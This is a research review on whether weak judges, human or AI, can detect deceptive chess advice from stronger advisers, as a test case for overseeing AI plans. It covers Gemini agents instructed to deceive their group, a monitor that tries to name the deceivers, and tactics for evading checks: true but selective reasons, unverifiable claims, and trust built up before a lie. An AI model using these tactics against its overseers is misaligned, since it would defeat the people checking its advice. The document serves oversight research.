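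Even a short series of games would give much stronger evidence than two. Suppose a player who wins 10 percent of games without advice plays ten games with the advisers. If the advice made no difference, the player would win four or more games only about 1 percent of the time. If it raised the player's winning rate to 50 percent, that would happen about 83 percent of the time. One reader suggested having the player face an equally strong program in about ten games in a row, with a single adviser whose aim is secret.

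The two games are more useful as examples of what can happen than as evidence of how often it happens. They show that a liar can earn more trust than an honest adviser by giving good advice, that an honest adviser can recommend a serious mistake, and that a player can reject a sound move because it looks like sabotage. To estimate frequencies from games like these, someone would have to use an engine to score every recommendation in the chat, including those the player rejected.

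### Single positions instead of whole games

A liar may need to lie only a few times in a whole game, so hours of play produce little evidence about deception. The player can also learn whom to trust from how earlier advice turned out. Several readers therefore suggested testing single positions. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane planned a version with anonymous advisers. Each position would have one clearly best move, which players rated about 2000 could nearly always find and weaker players could not. Most positions would require general judgement, since a short forced win is easy to check once someone points it out. No results seem to have appeared.

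Richard Willis, who had suggested the puzzles, tried something simpler in *AI debate* (2023). Willis wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, and asked readers to choose between their moves. In the first position, which had a fixed written debate, three readers with ratings of about 1450, 1900 and 2100 on various scales chose the liar's move. The test was weak because that move was also decent, but one answer shows how an honest adviser can lose an argument. The 1450 player first leaned towards the honest adviser, but switched sides because its long line of moves was too hard to follow and seemed deceptive.

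Another reader preferred the honest adviser's move because the alternative looked more natural, and the reader guessed that Willis had used an engine to find a position where the obvious move was wrong. The honest adviser's move was right, but Willis had taken the position from a collection of chess exercises.

In the second position, readers could question both advisers, but the advisers did not respond to each other. The honest adviser's move left White about two pawns ahead, while the liar's left White about two pawns behind, a difference of about 35 percentage points in winning chance on the Lichess curve. The 1450 player asked careful questions, even bluffing about ignoring both advisers to see how they would react, but ended up 75 percent confident in the liar. The liar had dismissed one black reply with a short line that won material, and the player never asked the honest adviser about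 it. Even after seeing an engine's analysis, the player could not understand why Black was better at the end of the line. Another player, rated about 1400, noticed that the liars ignored some of the opponent's obvious replies and leaned towards the honest adviser in both positions.

Willis played both advisers and knew everything the reader asked either of them, so the advisers were harder to catch in a contradiction. Very few readers took part, too. Still, two of them judged the same liar by different signs and reached opposite conclusions, and the one who investigated more thoroughly was wrong.

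Zane later wrote of organising only two games, and no other group appears to have published a replication with human advisers. A commenter on the first game suggested automating the experiment by having language models play all five parts, with access to chess programs of different strengths. The test by Le Mercier and colleagues comes closest to this, but it has no weak player who must judge the advice of stronger ones.

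## Controlled experiments on human players who receive chess advice

The LessWrong games had lying advisers, but there were only two games. Several hundred chess players have taken part in controlled experiments with advisers who were trying to help, so these experiments mostly measure how well people use honest advice. Their results also matter for detecting lies, because a player who ignores nearly all advice will reject bad advice along with good advice.

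### Players who keep their own answer

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports an experiment at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. The 102 players saw positions from past games and were asked who was ahead and by how much. The four possible answers were White or Black ahead by 0.7 or 2.4 pawns, and an engine's score decided which was correct. The players never had to choose a move.

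Each player had two rounds of ten positions, one with each of two advisers. In each round they spent up to eight minutes on their own answers, then saw the adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, was stronger than every participant and gave the correct answer for 75 percent of the positions. The other, a casual player without a rating, was right for 15 percent, less than random guessing would achieve. Both tried to answer correctly, so none of the bad advice was deliberate. The researchers told 54 players which adviser they had, and told the other 48 only that it was one of the two, with equal probability. They paid each player $10 if one answer, drawn at random from the player's 40 initial and revised answers, was correct.

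The master's advice raised the share of correct answers from 41.2 to 50.8 percent in the stronger half of the players, and from 32.9 to 42.5 percent in the weaker half. Copying all of the master's answers would have given both groups 75 percent, so the stronger players got 28 percent of the possible improvement and the weaker players 23 percent. After seeing the casual player's answers, both groups scored three or four points lower than before, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

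The table shows what players did when their first answer differed from the adviser's. The rest changed to a third answer.

| Players | Adviser | Kept own answer | Copied the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | Master, identified | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Weaker half | Casual player, identified | 78.8% | 14.0% |
| Weaker half | Not identified | 64.3% | 27.3% |
| Stronger half | Master, identified | 52.5% | 42.5% |
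| Stronger half | Casual player, identified | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Stronger half | Not identified | 79.7% | 15.3% |

Even players who knew they were hearing from a master kept their own answer in about half of the disagreements. When weaker players disagreed with the master, they compromised about one time in eight, moving closer to the master's answer without adopting it, compared with one time in forty for stronger players. Compromise is a poor strategy here. Someone who thinks Black is slightly better, hears that White is much better and settles on White being slightly better can only be right if the adviser is wrong.

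To estimate how much this stubbornness lowered scores, Bouacida and colleagues compared each player's score with the result of a simple rule, to follow any adviser who is right more often than you are. In the rounds with the master, the weaker half of players scored 30 percentage points below the rule and the stronger half 22 points below. Weaker players lost more from each piece of good advice they ignored because their own answers were worse. The researchers had not planned this analysis because they had not expected players to take so little advice.

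The researchers had planned to test whether good advice narrows the gap between strong and weak players. Players answered correctly 40.5 percent of the time when the weaker half was paired with the master and the stronger half with the casual player, and 38.4 percent of the time with the opposite pairing. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points, so good advice may still narrow the gap a little.

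The 30-point figure also leaves out the rounds with the casual player, which makes some sensible caution look like a mistake. Players who did not know which adviser they had could not choose to follow only one of them. Together the two advisers were right 45 percent of the time, about 14 points better than the weaker half of players did alone but only 3 points better than the stronger half. The stronger players therefore gave up very little by keeping 80 percent of their answers against an unidentified adviser.

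Overconfidence is one possible reason for ignoring the master. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated tournament players, who on average put their ability 89 Elo points above their actual rating. That is too little to explain the result in Lebanon. The rated players there averaged 1490, and someone at that level who believed they were 1579 would still expect to score only about one point in a hundred games against the master. The players might have been more overconfident about particular answers than about their overall strength. Bouacida and colleagues suggest that people may like to stay in control, though players who said they valued control were no more likely to keep their answers.

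Having people answer before they saw the advice may also have contributed, because people can become attached to an answer once they have written it down. Bouacida and colleagues say it is unclear whether answering first makes people take more advice or less. The same uncertainty applies to Miller and colleagues' proposal, in which the judge commits to a move before hearing the adviser. If committing makes judges stubborn, it will raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. An experimenter could check this by letting half of the judges hear the advice first.

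### Could the players tell good advice from bad?

The players who did not know their adviser's identity come closest to a test of detection, because they had only the adviser's answers to judge by. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell whether to listen. In a regression that controlled for each player's rating and how far off their first answer was, they kept their own answer about 2 percentage points less often with the master than with the casual player, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Among players who knew who was advising them, the difference was about 19 points. Those players relied on what they knew about the adviser, and there is no sign that they got anything from the advice itself.

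The conditions were hard because players had four minutes to reconsider ten positions, an average of 24 seconds each, and the adviser supplied an answer without a reason or a line of play. A player can test a recommended move by looking for the opponent's best reply. Someone who does this in Légal's trap may find White's checkmate, but no single reply refutes the bare claim that White is 0.7 pawns ahead.

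Still, a careful player could have learned something about the adviser by considering all ten answers together. If the player was certain of three answers and all positions were equally hard, the master would agree on all three about 42 percent of the time and the casual player about 0.3 percent. Three matching answers would be strong evidence that the adviser was the master. Perhaps few players were certain of three answers, or perhaps they treated each position separately.

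Perfect checking would have added about six to nine points to the score a player could get by copying the master. Copying would have scored 75 percent. A player who always recognised the correct answer when either they or the master had given it would have scored about 81 percent in the weaker half and 84 percent in the stronger half. Most of the benefit was therefore available to anyone who simply trusted the master.

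Comparing advisers only indirectly measures whether players can detect bad advice, because the master was wrong a quarter of the time and the casual player was occasionally right. A direct measure would compare how often players rejected wrong answers with how often they rejected correct ones, whoever gave them. Researchers could calculate this from the tournament data without another experiment.

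### What reasons add

The advisers in Lebanon gave no reasons. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) tested whether reasons help players who receive an engine's moves. The version of Stockfish they used scored positions with a formula of more than 100 factors, such as how many moves a side has available and how exposed its king is. Their program finds the factors that contribute most to the recommended move's score and turns each one into a sentence. It can use the same method to explain why a move the player chose is worse.

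A second version of the program adds knowledge that the formula lacks. For example, the formula has no factor for checkmate, so the first version could recommend a checkmating move but give a much less important reason for it.

The participants played chess endgames with at most 12 pieces over several days. Players who received reasons from the second version won significantly more often and chose better moves than players in two comparison groups that received no reasons. Das and Chernova report that reasons improved play even after the program stopped giving them, which suggests that players had learned something about endgames and were not just copying.

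All the recommendations came from Stockfish, and none was deliberately bad, so the experiment shows that reasons help people learn from a good adviser, but not whether they help people reject a bad one. A dishonest adviser could even use the same program to argue for a losing move with only true statements. Nearly every move improves something, and the adviser could choose from more than 100 factors and mention only those that favour the move. For example, in Légal's trap, "this move wins the queen" is a true statement about a move that gets Black checkmated.

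People might also accept a move merely because it comes with a reason. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that can separate the effect of a reason's content from the effect of its presence. Participants received recommendations of the best moves in simple puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Some received no explanation, some received an explanation they could use, and some received a "placebic" one, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing helpful. All participants then solved test puzzles.

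The recommended moves were correct here as well, but the same design could test deception. Judges would receive good and bad moves with each kind of explanation. If empty reasons raised acceptance of good and bad moves equally, they would be making judges more trusting without helping them tell the moves apart. Useful reasons should raise acceptance of good moves more than of bad ones, unless the adviser is good at inventing reasons for bad moves.

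### A warning instead of a move

An adviser can also tell the player that a decision is important and leave the choice to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with recommending a move in an experiment they describe in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an article for the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move, an attention signal. In the remaining games, the players had no help.

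Both signals, the recommended move and the warning, led to better results than no help. Players who saw the recommended move did best at the critical moments, but on the moves that followed they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and had trouble regaining their rhythm. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Players who got a warning improved less at the critical moment, but they slowed down, thought harder and also played better afterwards.

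For expert players, attention signals, which warn that a position is critical, provided over 70 percent of the benefit of action signals, which recommend a move. Much of the benefit experts get from a recommended move may therefore come from learning that the position is critical. Novices gained less from a warning alone, presumably because knowing that a position is critical does not help someone who cannot find the right move.

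All the signals were accurate, so players never had a good reason to reject one, and the experiment could not measure whether they would detect bad advice. But it suggests how players treat an engine they trust. They decided quickly when shown a recommended move, and one participant admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The players in Lebanon were much more stubborn, but their advisers were human. Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers deliberately, because chess players have long regarded engine analysis as the gold standard. People who overrule a master half the time might accept nearly everything an engine recommends.

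A player who has stopped calculating will not catch bad advice. An attention signal avoids part of this problem because it doesn't recommend a move, so the player can't be given a bad one and still has to think. But a player who is used to accurate warnings may relax when none comes. A hostile adviser could therefore give honest warnings for most of the game and stay silent before the decisive mistake.

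Poulidis and colleagues attribute the worse play after recommended moves to players' reduced effort and interrupted thinking. Another possible cause is that the engine's move leads to a position that the player would not have chosen and finds difficult to handle. Even a player who had been concentrating fully would then do worse.

### The best move depends on who plays on

Narayanan and colleagues provide evidence for this second cause. Their players all started from a position they had not reached themselves and saw no recommendations, so they had no chance to become lazy. Any difference in results between two moves therefore had to come from the positions those moves led to.

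Their method relies on two value functions, which give the expected result of a game from a given position, assuming the players continue in a certain way. Stockfish's value function assumes strong play by both sides. The other, which comes from a neural network trained on human games, assumes both sides play like people of a given rating. The two can rank the same moves differently.

Suppose a player can choose between an attack and an exchange of pieces. The attack wins by force, but only if the player finds three difficult moves in a row. A player who misses any of them has a 10 percent chance of winning. A weaker player who finds each move with probability 0.6 will find all three 21.6 percent of the time, so their chance of winning with the attack is 0.216 + 0.784 × 0.1, or about 29 percent. A stronger player who finds each move with probability 0.95 wins about 87 percent of the time.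 The exchange leads to a simple endgame that most people can play reasonably well.

| Who plays on | Winning chance after the attack | Winning chance after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | 100% | 80% |
| Stronger player | 87% | 75% |
| Weaker player | 29% | 65% |

An engine would classify the exchange as a blunder because it lowers the winning chance by 20 percentage points, but for the weaker player it is the better move by 36 points.

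The 20 players in the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues came from local chess clubs. Seven were rated 800 to 1600, six 1600 to 2000, and seven 2000 to 2400. Each played 30 fast games against the network, which imitated a human of roughly their level. Ten games began just after Stockfish's best move, ten after the move with the highest value for a player of that rating, and ten after the move a human had chosen in the original game. Because the move had already been made, the experiment measured how much each move helped the player, not whether players would accept advice or detect bad advice.

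The network had predicted that its own choice would beat Stockfish's by at least 20 percentage points at every level, but the actual advantage was over 35 points for the weakest group and absent for the strongest. Strong players can apparently follow up Stockfish's moves better than the network predicted, and weak players perhaps worse. The strongest group played about 70 games per type of move, which gives the difference a standard error of roughly 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the network's moves in that group, but probably not one of 20 points or more.

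Selecting the positions by predicted difference also biases the comparison. Because some predictions are too high and others too low, picking the largest favours positions where the network has overestimated the difference. Even with an unbiased network, the differences measured in the experiment would then be smaller on average than predicted. Narayanan and colleagues selected positions this way anyway because the differences in randomly chosen ones were so small that measuring them with real players could have taken tens of thousands of games.

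The result also depends on how often the player gets help. Narayanan and colleagues simulated full games in which an assistant replaced some of the player's moves. For players rated 800, the network's choices gave better results than Stockfish's even when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, the network's choices were better only when the assistant made up to about one move in twenty. With more frequent help, Stockfish's choices did better because the assistant could play many of the precise follow-up moves they required.

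How good a plan is therefore depends on who carries it out. In the example above, an adviser who recommends the attack and then leaves has harmed the weaker player, but one who stays to supply the three difficult moves has won the game for them. The players who received action signals were in the first situation, since they got help at a few critical moments and had to play the other moves on their own. This may explain some of their later mistakes. Researchers could measure how much by having other players, who had received no signals, continue from the same positions.

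A hostile adviser could take advantage of this if it could predict how the judge would play on, as the advisers in Miller and colleagues' proposal should learn to do. It could recommend the engine's best move in exactly those positions where the judge would mishandle what follows. Every recommendation would have a centipawn loss of zero, so a test that used only the engine's scores would detect no bad advice, even though the player kept losing. Such chances seem to be rare in ordinary positions, but an adviser that waited for them might need only one or two per game. Also scoring each recommendation with a model of human play would expose the pattern.

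### What a false label could do

The participants in these experiments had little reason to suspect that an adviser was lying, so their results are a useful baseline for experiments in which judges know the adviser might lie. The players in Lebanon who knew their adviser was an honest master still kept their own answers in about half of the disagreements. If judges in a test of deception also reject half of the good advice they disagree with, suspicion may explain few of those rejections. An experimenter could measure the effect of suspicion by giving some judges the same advice from an adviser they know to be honest.

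An adviser's honest mistakes are a poor substitute for deliberate lies in these experiments. Honest advisers make mistakes in positions they understand poorly, and the judge may understand some of those positions better. A liar can give bad advice in the positions that the judge misunderstands and good advice in the rest. The casual player in Lebanon was wrong 85 percent of the time, far more often than a competent liar would risk. Even so, players who could not identify this adviser did not reject the casual player's answers noticeably more often than the master's.

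Players did react strongly to the adviser's identity when they knew it. Knowing it helped them more than anything else in the experiment, but only because the information was true. A liar could exploit this reaction. If the researchers had presented the casual player's answers as the master's, and players had responded only to the label, the weaker half would have copied these mostly wrong answers in 39 percent of disagreements instead of 14 percent, and the stronger half in 43 percent instead of 10 percent.

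An adviser can also earn a good reputation by giving accurate advice, as Aphyer did. Researchers could use the experiment with action signals to test how much this helps a later lie. They could replace one recommended move per game with a plausible blunder, early in the game for some players and after a long run of accurate signals for others. The positions should be equally difficult. If players accepted the late blunder more often, the accurate signals had made them less careful. For ethical reasons, researchers would have to tell players beforehand that some signals might be wrong. This warning could make them reject more of the correct signals too, so a third group should receive the same warning and only accurate advice.

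## Language models that receive deceptive chess advice

Le Mercier and colleagues warned some of their groups of four Gemini models that one member might be dishonest. One member was lying in some of the warned groups, while all four were honest in others. Each copy of the model, or agent, gave advice and then voted on the move, so the honest agents judged the deceiver's advice.

### How the group picks a move

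Stockfish 16 is the opponent, playing at a rating of about 2200. On the group's turn, Stockfish ranks its 20 best moves and offers the group four of them, which it classes as best, decent, mediocre and worst. Compared with the best move, the decent move typically loses 32 centipawns, the mediocre move 59 and the worst move 514, so usually only the worst is a blunder. The agents see the four moves in random order, without the scores.

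Each agent first analyses one of the four moves and grades it on a five-point scale. All the agents then read each other's analyses and recommend a move. In the final vote, each names a first and a second choice. The move with the most first choices wins, and second choices break ties.

The agents have no memory of earlier turns, and a random draw picks one of them as the deceiver each turn. A deceiver therefore can't earn trust with good advice and exploit it later, as Aphyer planned to do.

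Each type of group played 20 games from the same 20 openings, with a limit of 20 moves by the group per game. Stockfish scored the final position in centipawns from the group's perspective. Le Mercier and colleagues rely mainly on the median of these scores.

| Group | Median final score | Mean final score | Moves losing over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 | −7.8 | 4.0% |
| Four honest agents | +198 | +270.7 | 0.8% |
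| One weak but honest member | +91 | +86.7 | 2.0% |
| One deceiver | −116 | −89.9 | 3.3% |
| One deceiver, more damaging version | −284.5 | −58.9 | 5.0% |
| Four honest agents, warned | +46.5 | +159.2 | 2.0% |
| One weak but honest member, warned | +64 | +145.2 | 4.0% |
| One deceiver, warned | +72 | +161.5 | 3.4% |
| More damaging deceiver, warned | +145 | +246.3 | 2.3% |

### Harm from lies and harm from bad chess

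Four honest agents did better than one because they made large mistakes a fifth as often, even though the single agent chose the best move more often (71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent). This is consistent with the view that a few serious errors decide chess games.

One deceiver more than cancelled the benefit of working together. The median position's chance of winning, on the Lichess curve, fell from 67 percent to 39 percent, and to 26 percent with the more damaging version of the deceiver.

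A deceiver can harm the group both by persuading the others to play a bad move and by taking the place of a fourth competent analyst. To measure the second effect, Le Mercier and colleagues replaced one agent with a much weaker model, a version of Grok, that was trying to help. Playing alone against Stockfish set to a rating of only 1320, this model lost about as badly as a program that picked moves at random. Yet it lowered the group's median by only 107 centipawns, compared with 314 for the first deceiver and 482.5 for the more damaging version. By this measure, about a third of the first deceiver's harm came from the loss of a good analyst and the rest from deception.

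The split is rough. By mean score, the weak member did about half as much damage as either deceiver, and the "more damaging" deceiver did slightly less damage than the other. The significance tests compare each group with the four honest agents, and only the weak member's group did not differ significantly from them. A direct comparison between the weak member and a deceiver would be stronger evidence.

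The weak member and the deceiver also recommended different moves. The deceiver argued for a move other than the best one in 89 percent of turns, and in 86 percent in the more damaging version. An agent choosing at random among the four moves would miss the best one in 75 percent of turns. So the deceiver may have done more harm partly because it gave bad advice more often, not only because it argued dishonestly.

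The group rejected most of this bad advice. When the deceiver recommended a move worse than the best one, the group played it 15 percent of the time, or 20 percent with the more damaging version of the deceiver. By the measure used for human judges, these are detection rates of 85 and 80 percent, though some of the rejected moves were nearly as good as the best. The bad advice that the group followed was still enough to ruin the typical game. Four honest agents made a mistake of over 200 centipawns in about one game out of eight, while a group with the more damaging deceiver made about one such mistake per game.

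### Three judges who fail together

In a larger collection of 4,644 turns with a deceiver, none of the three honest agents voted for the deceiver's move in 69 percent of turns, all three did in 25 percent, and they split in the other 6 percent. If each agent had voted for the deceiver's move just as often, but independently of the others, all three would have done so in about 2 percent of turns. Adding copies of the same judge therefore protects much less than it seems to.

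Le Mercier and colleagues think the agents persuade each other, so that once two accept the deceiver's argument, the third follows. Copies of one model may also overlook the same refutation, which would produce a similar pattern. Testing a group of different models could help separate the two explanations.

Persuasion did not always lead to harm. The researchers classified the damage in 634 turns in which all three honest agents followed the deceiver, and in 548 of those turns the move lost less than 30 centipawns.

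Unanimous votes were also a less reliable sign of a good move when one agent was a deceiver. When all four agents were honest, unanimous moves lost an average of 19 centipawns, less than moves that divided the group. With a deceiver present, unanimous moves lost an average of 80, because the deceiver was one of the four voters and unanimity usually meant that the others had accepted its choice. Alex, the player in the first LessWrong game, treated unanimous advice as a strong sign that a move was good, which would have misled him here.

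### Naming the deceiver

The researchers also gave complete transcripts to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it to identify the deceivers. It found 52 of 132, a recall of 0.394, and wrongly accused 22 honest agents, so its precision (the share of accusations that were correct) was 0.703. If it assessed all three honest agents in every transcript, its false alarm rate was under 6 percent and its d′ was about 1.3. It did much better than guessing but made too few accusations to catch most deceivers.

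When Gemini failed to spot a deceiver, it had usually assumed that an agent who argued sensibly for a decent move must be honest, since a deceiver would recommend a bad one. Its false accusations were mostly against agents who had changed their minds after reading the others' analyses, even though the discussion is meant to change minds. In honest groups, the discussion changed the preferred move in 23 percent of turns, and nearly two thirds of those changes were improvements.

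These results come from early versions of the deceiver, so they don't show how Gemini would do against the more damaging version. They suggest that rejecting a deceiver's bad move is easier than identifying the deceiver. The agents turned down most of the deceiver's bad recommendations, but the same model missed 61 percent of the deceivers when it read the whole discussion.

### What a warning costs

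When nobody was lying, a warning that one agent might be a deceiver cut the median score from +198 to +46.5. The agents treated this possibility as fact and accused each other. Some accused themselves, including one that reasoned, "since I generated that absurd reasoning, I must have been the imposter". When the weak but honest member was present, the others mistook its bad chess for lies. Warned agents also generated 57 percent more reasoning text per turn.

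It is less clear whether the warning made them play worse. Warned agents chose the best move slightly more often than unwarned ones (66.6 percent against 65.2), but they also made more large mistakes. The two groups differed significantly on a joint test of four statistics. However, one of these was the amount of reasoning before the vote, which was nearly 80 percent higher for warned agents and may account for most of the result. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the warning affected the agents' deliberation more than their play.

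With a deceiver present, the warned groups did much better than the unwarned ones. The median rose from −116 to +72, and from −284.5 to +145 with the more damaging deceiver. But the researchers had also changed how they assigned moves to the deceiver, which now argued for a move worse than the best one in only 77 percent of turns. When it did, the warned group played that move 10 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the unwarned group. With the more damaging deceiver, the figures were 17.5 and 20 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better advice rather than better judgement.

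If the mean scores are taken at face value, a warning worsens the group's result by 112 centipawns when every agent is honest and improves it by 251 to 305 when one is lying. A warning would then be worthwhile if the probability of a deceiver is above roughly 30 percent. A separate monitor that silently removed suspected agents restored the group to about the level of four honest agents without a warning.

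### One model, four moves and no skill gap

The experiment used a single model for the honest agents and the deceiver because testing more models would have cost too much. Gemini was by far the best of the eight configurations the researchers tried, and five of the others did about as badly as random choice. Le Mercier and colleagues expect the same kinds of failure in other models but not the same numbers, and they don't claim the results apply to deceptive advisers outside chess.

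Stockfish's selection of moves also makes the judges' task easier. The four moves always include the best one, so the judges never have to find a good alternative themselves, and the deceiver can't look beyond those four moves for a trap that suits them.

Most importantly, the experiment doesn't include a deceiver more skilled than its judges. A deceiver that sees no further ahead than they do can't deliberately choose a move whose refutation is too deep for them to find. The experiment therefore measures how much damage an equally skilled deceiver can do, which is probably less than a stronger one could.

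Language models have recently become strong enough to fill this gap. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, estimated the rating of o3, an OpenAI model, at about 758 when it ran with little reasoning. Ten months later, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and their own small model, Queen, at 2697. (The two studies used different rating scales, so the difference between 758 and 2201 is only a rough guide to progress.)

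Queen was built to explain its moves, so it could advise Gemini. Queen is rated about 500 points higher, so Gemini would score only about 5% in games against it. Stockfish at full strength could still grade both. The researchers trained Queen to be helpful, so someone would first have to train or instruct a version of it to deceive.

### Checking the reasons as well as the move

An engine's score for a move doesn't show whether the adviser's reasons are true. Reasons helped human novices learn from an honest engine, but a deceiver can use them to make a bad move look good. A tool that found false statements in an argument would give a weak judge evidence besides its own judgment of the position.

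In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for chess commentary. A language model, GPT-5.4, first splits the text into claims and adds the moves that lead to the position each one describes. It then splits each claim into parts it can check. To check them, it can call more than 15 programs, which list the pieces that attack a square, play through a line or use Stockfish to evaluate a move.

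In one example, a commentary praises a queen move to e4 because it centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The move does centralise the queen, but the program that lists the queen's targets shows that it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Either error is enough to make the whole claim false.

Hebbar and colleagues had six models comment on 325 moves from a textbook, recent tournaments and positions where people tend to go wrong. Four of the models also wrote commentary with access to the chess programs. The table shows the share of checkable parts of the commentary that were false.

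| Model | Without chess programs | With chess programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested |

(With the programs, Gemini ran out of permitted calls and wrote nothing for 30 percent of the positions.)

The models were also poor at recognising bad moves without the programs. GPT-5.4 criticised 5 of the 41 bad moves and 34 of the 224 sound ones, which is no better than chance. With the programs, it criticised all 41 bad moves and only 2 sound ones, but it could then read Stockfish's evaluation. The instruction to explain a move as a chess teacher may also have discouraged criticism.

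A judge that only reads the commentary can easily miss such errors. Hebbar and colleagues compared their method with an earlier automated grader, which is given engine analysis but doesn't check individual claims. That grader gave at least four out of five for relevance to a third of the 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checked parts were false.

### How far to trust the checker

Four players with Lichess ratings between 1800 and 2200 checked 50 of the claims without seeing the automated checker's verdicts. On average, they agreed with the checker 74.5 percent of the time, which is near the low end of the 73 to 91 percent agreement between pairs of players.

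The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of verdict. When the checker called a claim false, between 83 and 94 percent of a player's verdicts agreed. When it called a claim true, only 14 to 57 percent did. The sample contained 35 claims of the first kind and 15 of the second, so a checker that rejected everything might have agreed with the players about as often. (Hebbar and colleagues counted claims that players called "mostly correct" as false, because the checker follows the same strict rule.)

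A flag from this checker is therefore good evidence that a claim is wrong, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the claim is right. The checker missed 21 percent of the 29 claims that all four players confidently called false, while the same model without the chess programs missed 48 percent.

The checker also rejects some true claims. One commentary stated that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The checker tried several white replies and found that the knight move was still legal after each. This supported the claim, but the checker called it false. The programs had returned the right information, and the language model had misread it.

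### Claims that can't be settled by looking at the board

The programs can check any claim about where a piece stands, what it attacks, whether a capture is legal or how much material each side has. With Stockfish, they can also check whether a line wins material or whether a reply is forced. A claimed threat passes if the threatened move is legal, even if it would achieve nothing. Checking a claim that the threat wins a piece requires an engine's evaluation.

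The test for plans is similarly weak, because the checker accepts any plan whose moves are possible, even a bad one. Suppose an adviser in Légal's trap tells Black to take White's queen, then move the black queen to e7 and castle. Those moves are legal after most white replies, so the plan would probably pass. But White's best reply leads to checkmate a move later, before Black can carry out the plan.

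Hebbar and colleagues class as unverifiable any claim that a move takes the initiative, creates pressure or improves piece coordination, and they leave these claims out of the error rates. A deceiver who knew this could avoid exposure by relying mainly on such claims, much as Max's advisers argued from general principles that he couldn't test.

Commentary can also mislead by leaving things out. Even the best commentaries covered only 58 percent of the points that expert annotators had made. One called a queen check decisive and made only defensible claims, but never mentioned the rook sacrifice that won White's queen.

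An adviser can give true reasons for a move that are not the reasons it chose the move. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether the two match, using 200 endgame puzzles and several styles of explanation.

### Testing a plan by following it

A plan is easier to check when the adviser states it as a line of moves. Bhaskar and colleagues had models give a recommended move and the line they expected to follow, then checked both for blunders with Stockfish. In ordinary positions, the Queen model's first move avoided blunders 97 percent of the time, but its whole line did so only 67 percent of the time. A judge who tested only the recommended move would have missed most of the faulty lines.

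*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) measured how well players did when they followed plans written in plain language. Thirty students solved chess puzzles without a plan, with a plan from a chess book, or with a plan that o3 had written from an engine's analysis. Stockfish then evaluated the positions they reached.

When the opponent always played the engine's preferred reply, the students reached positions with an average winning chance of 45 percent without a plan, 57 percent with a plan from the book and 60 percent with a plan from o3. The researchers then tried three replies at each step and continued with the one that the student handled worst. The averages fell to 44, 53 and 51 percent. The plans from o3 lost more value than the book's when the opponent left the expected line, although the differences between the two kinds of plan were small.

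All of these plans were honest. The same test could expose a harmful plan even if every statement in it were true, because players who followed it would end up in worse positions than players without a plan.

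## How a game position differs from an open-world plan

Someone judging advice in chess can get help from the board that a reviewer of a real plan lacks, but the reviewer also has options unavailable to a chess player. A detection rate measured in chess could therefore overstate or understate the rate for real plans. For most of these differences, the direction of the error can be worked out, but not its size.

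### Rules and goals

A chess player can list every legal reply to a move. In Légal's trap, Black's king has only one legal move after White's check, and a judge can confirm this from the rules, whatever the adviser claims. Reviewers of an open-world plan have no such list. A supplier who receives a revised contract may sign it, ignore it, go bankrupt or sue, and the reviewer may never think of the response that ruins the plan. Chess tests therefore probably overstate how often reviewers catch flaws that depend on an unforeseen response. An experimenter could make the test more like open-world review by using a chess variant that the adviser knows well and the judges have only just learned, provided an engine can play it.

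Chess players also agree on what counts as success. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that problems of social policy are "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science handles. Their reasons were that nobody can describe social problems definitively and that people disagree about what the public good is. If people cannot agree whether a plan is good, an experimenter cannot calculate a detection rate, and a dishonest adviser can defend a harmful consequence as a reasonable compromise. Later scholars have questioned such a sharp division, and many plans fall in between. For example, managers moving a company's records to a new database may disagree about the budget, but they all want the records to arrive intact.

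Miller and colleagues suggest testing advisers whose aims only partly conflict with the player's. For example, an adviser might care only about capturing the opponent's queen at some point. Winning a queen usually helps, so much of its advice would be good, and a judge might find it harder to recognise than an adviser who wants the player to lose. The engine could still score every move.

### Choices and opponents

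The reviewer of a real plan often sees one proposal and no alternatives. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of a person who asks an AI system where to go on holiday. If the system answers "Alaska", the person cannot tell whether a better answer exists. They propose having a second system compete with the first to convince the person. The second system might suggest Bali, the first might object that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the second might reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

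In chess, a judge can list every alternative to the recommended move, and there are rarely more than a few dozen. Le Mercier and colleagues reduced them to four and always included the best, which probably raised the detection rate. An experimenter could measure this effect by showing some judges four moves and others only the recommended move, and by sometimes leaving the best move out of the four.

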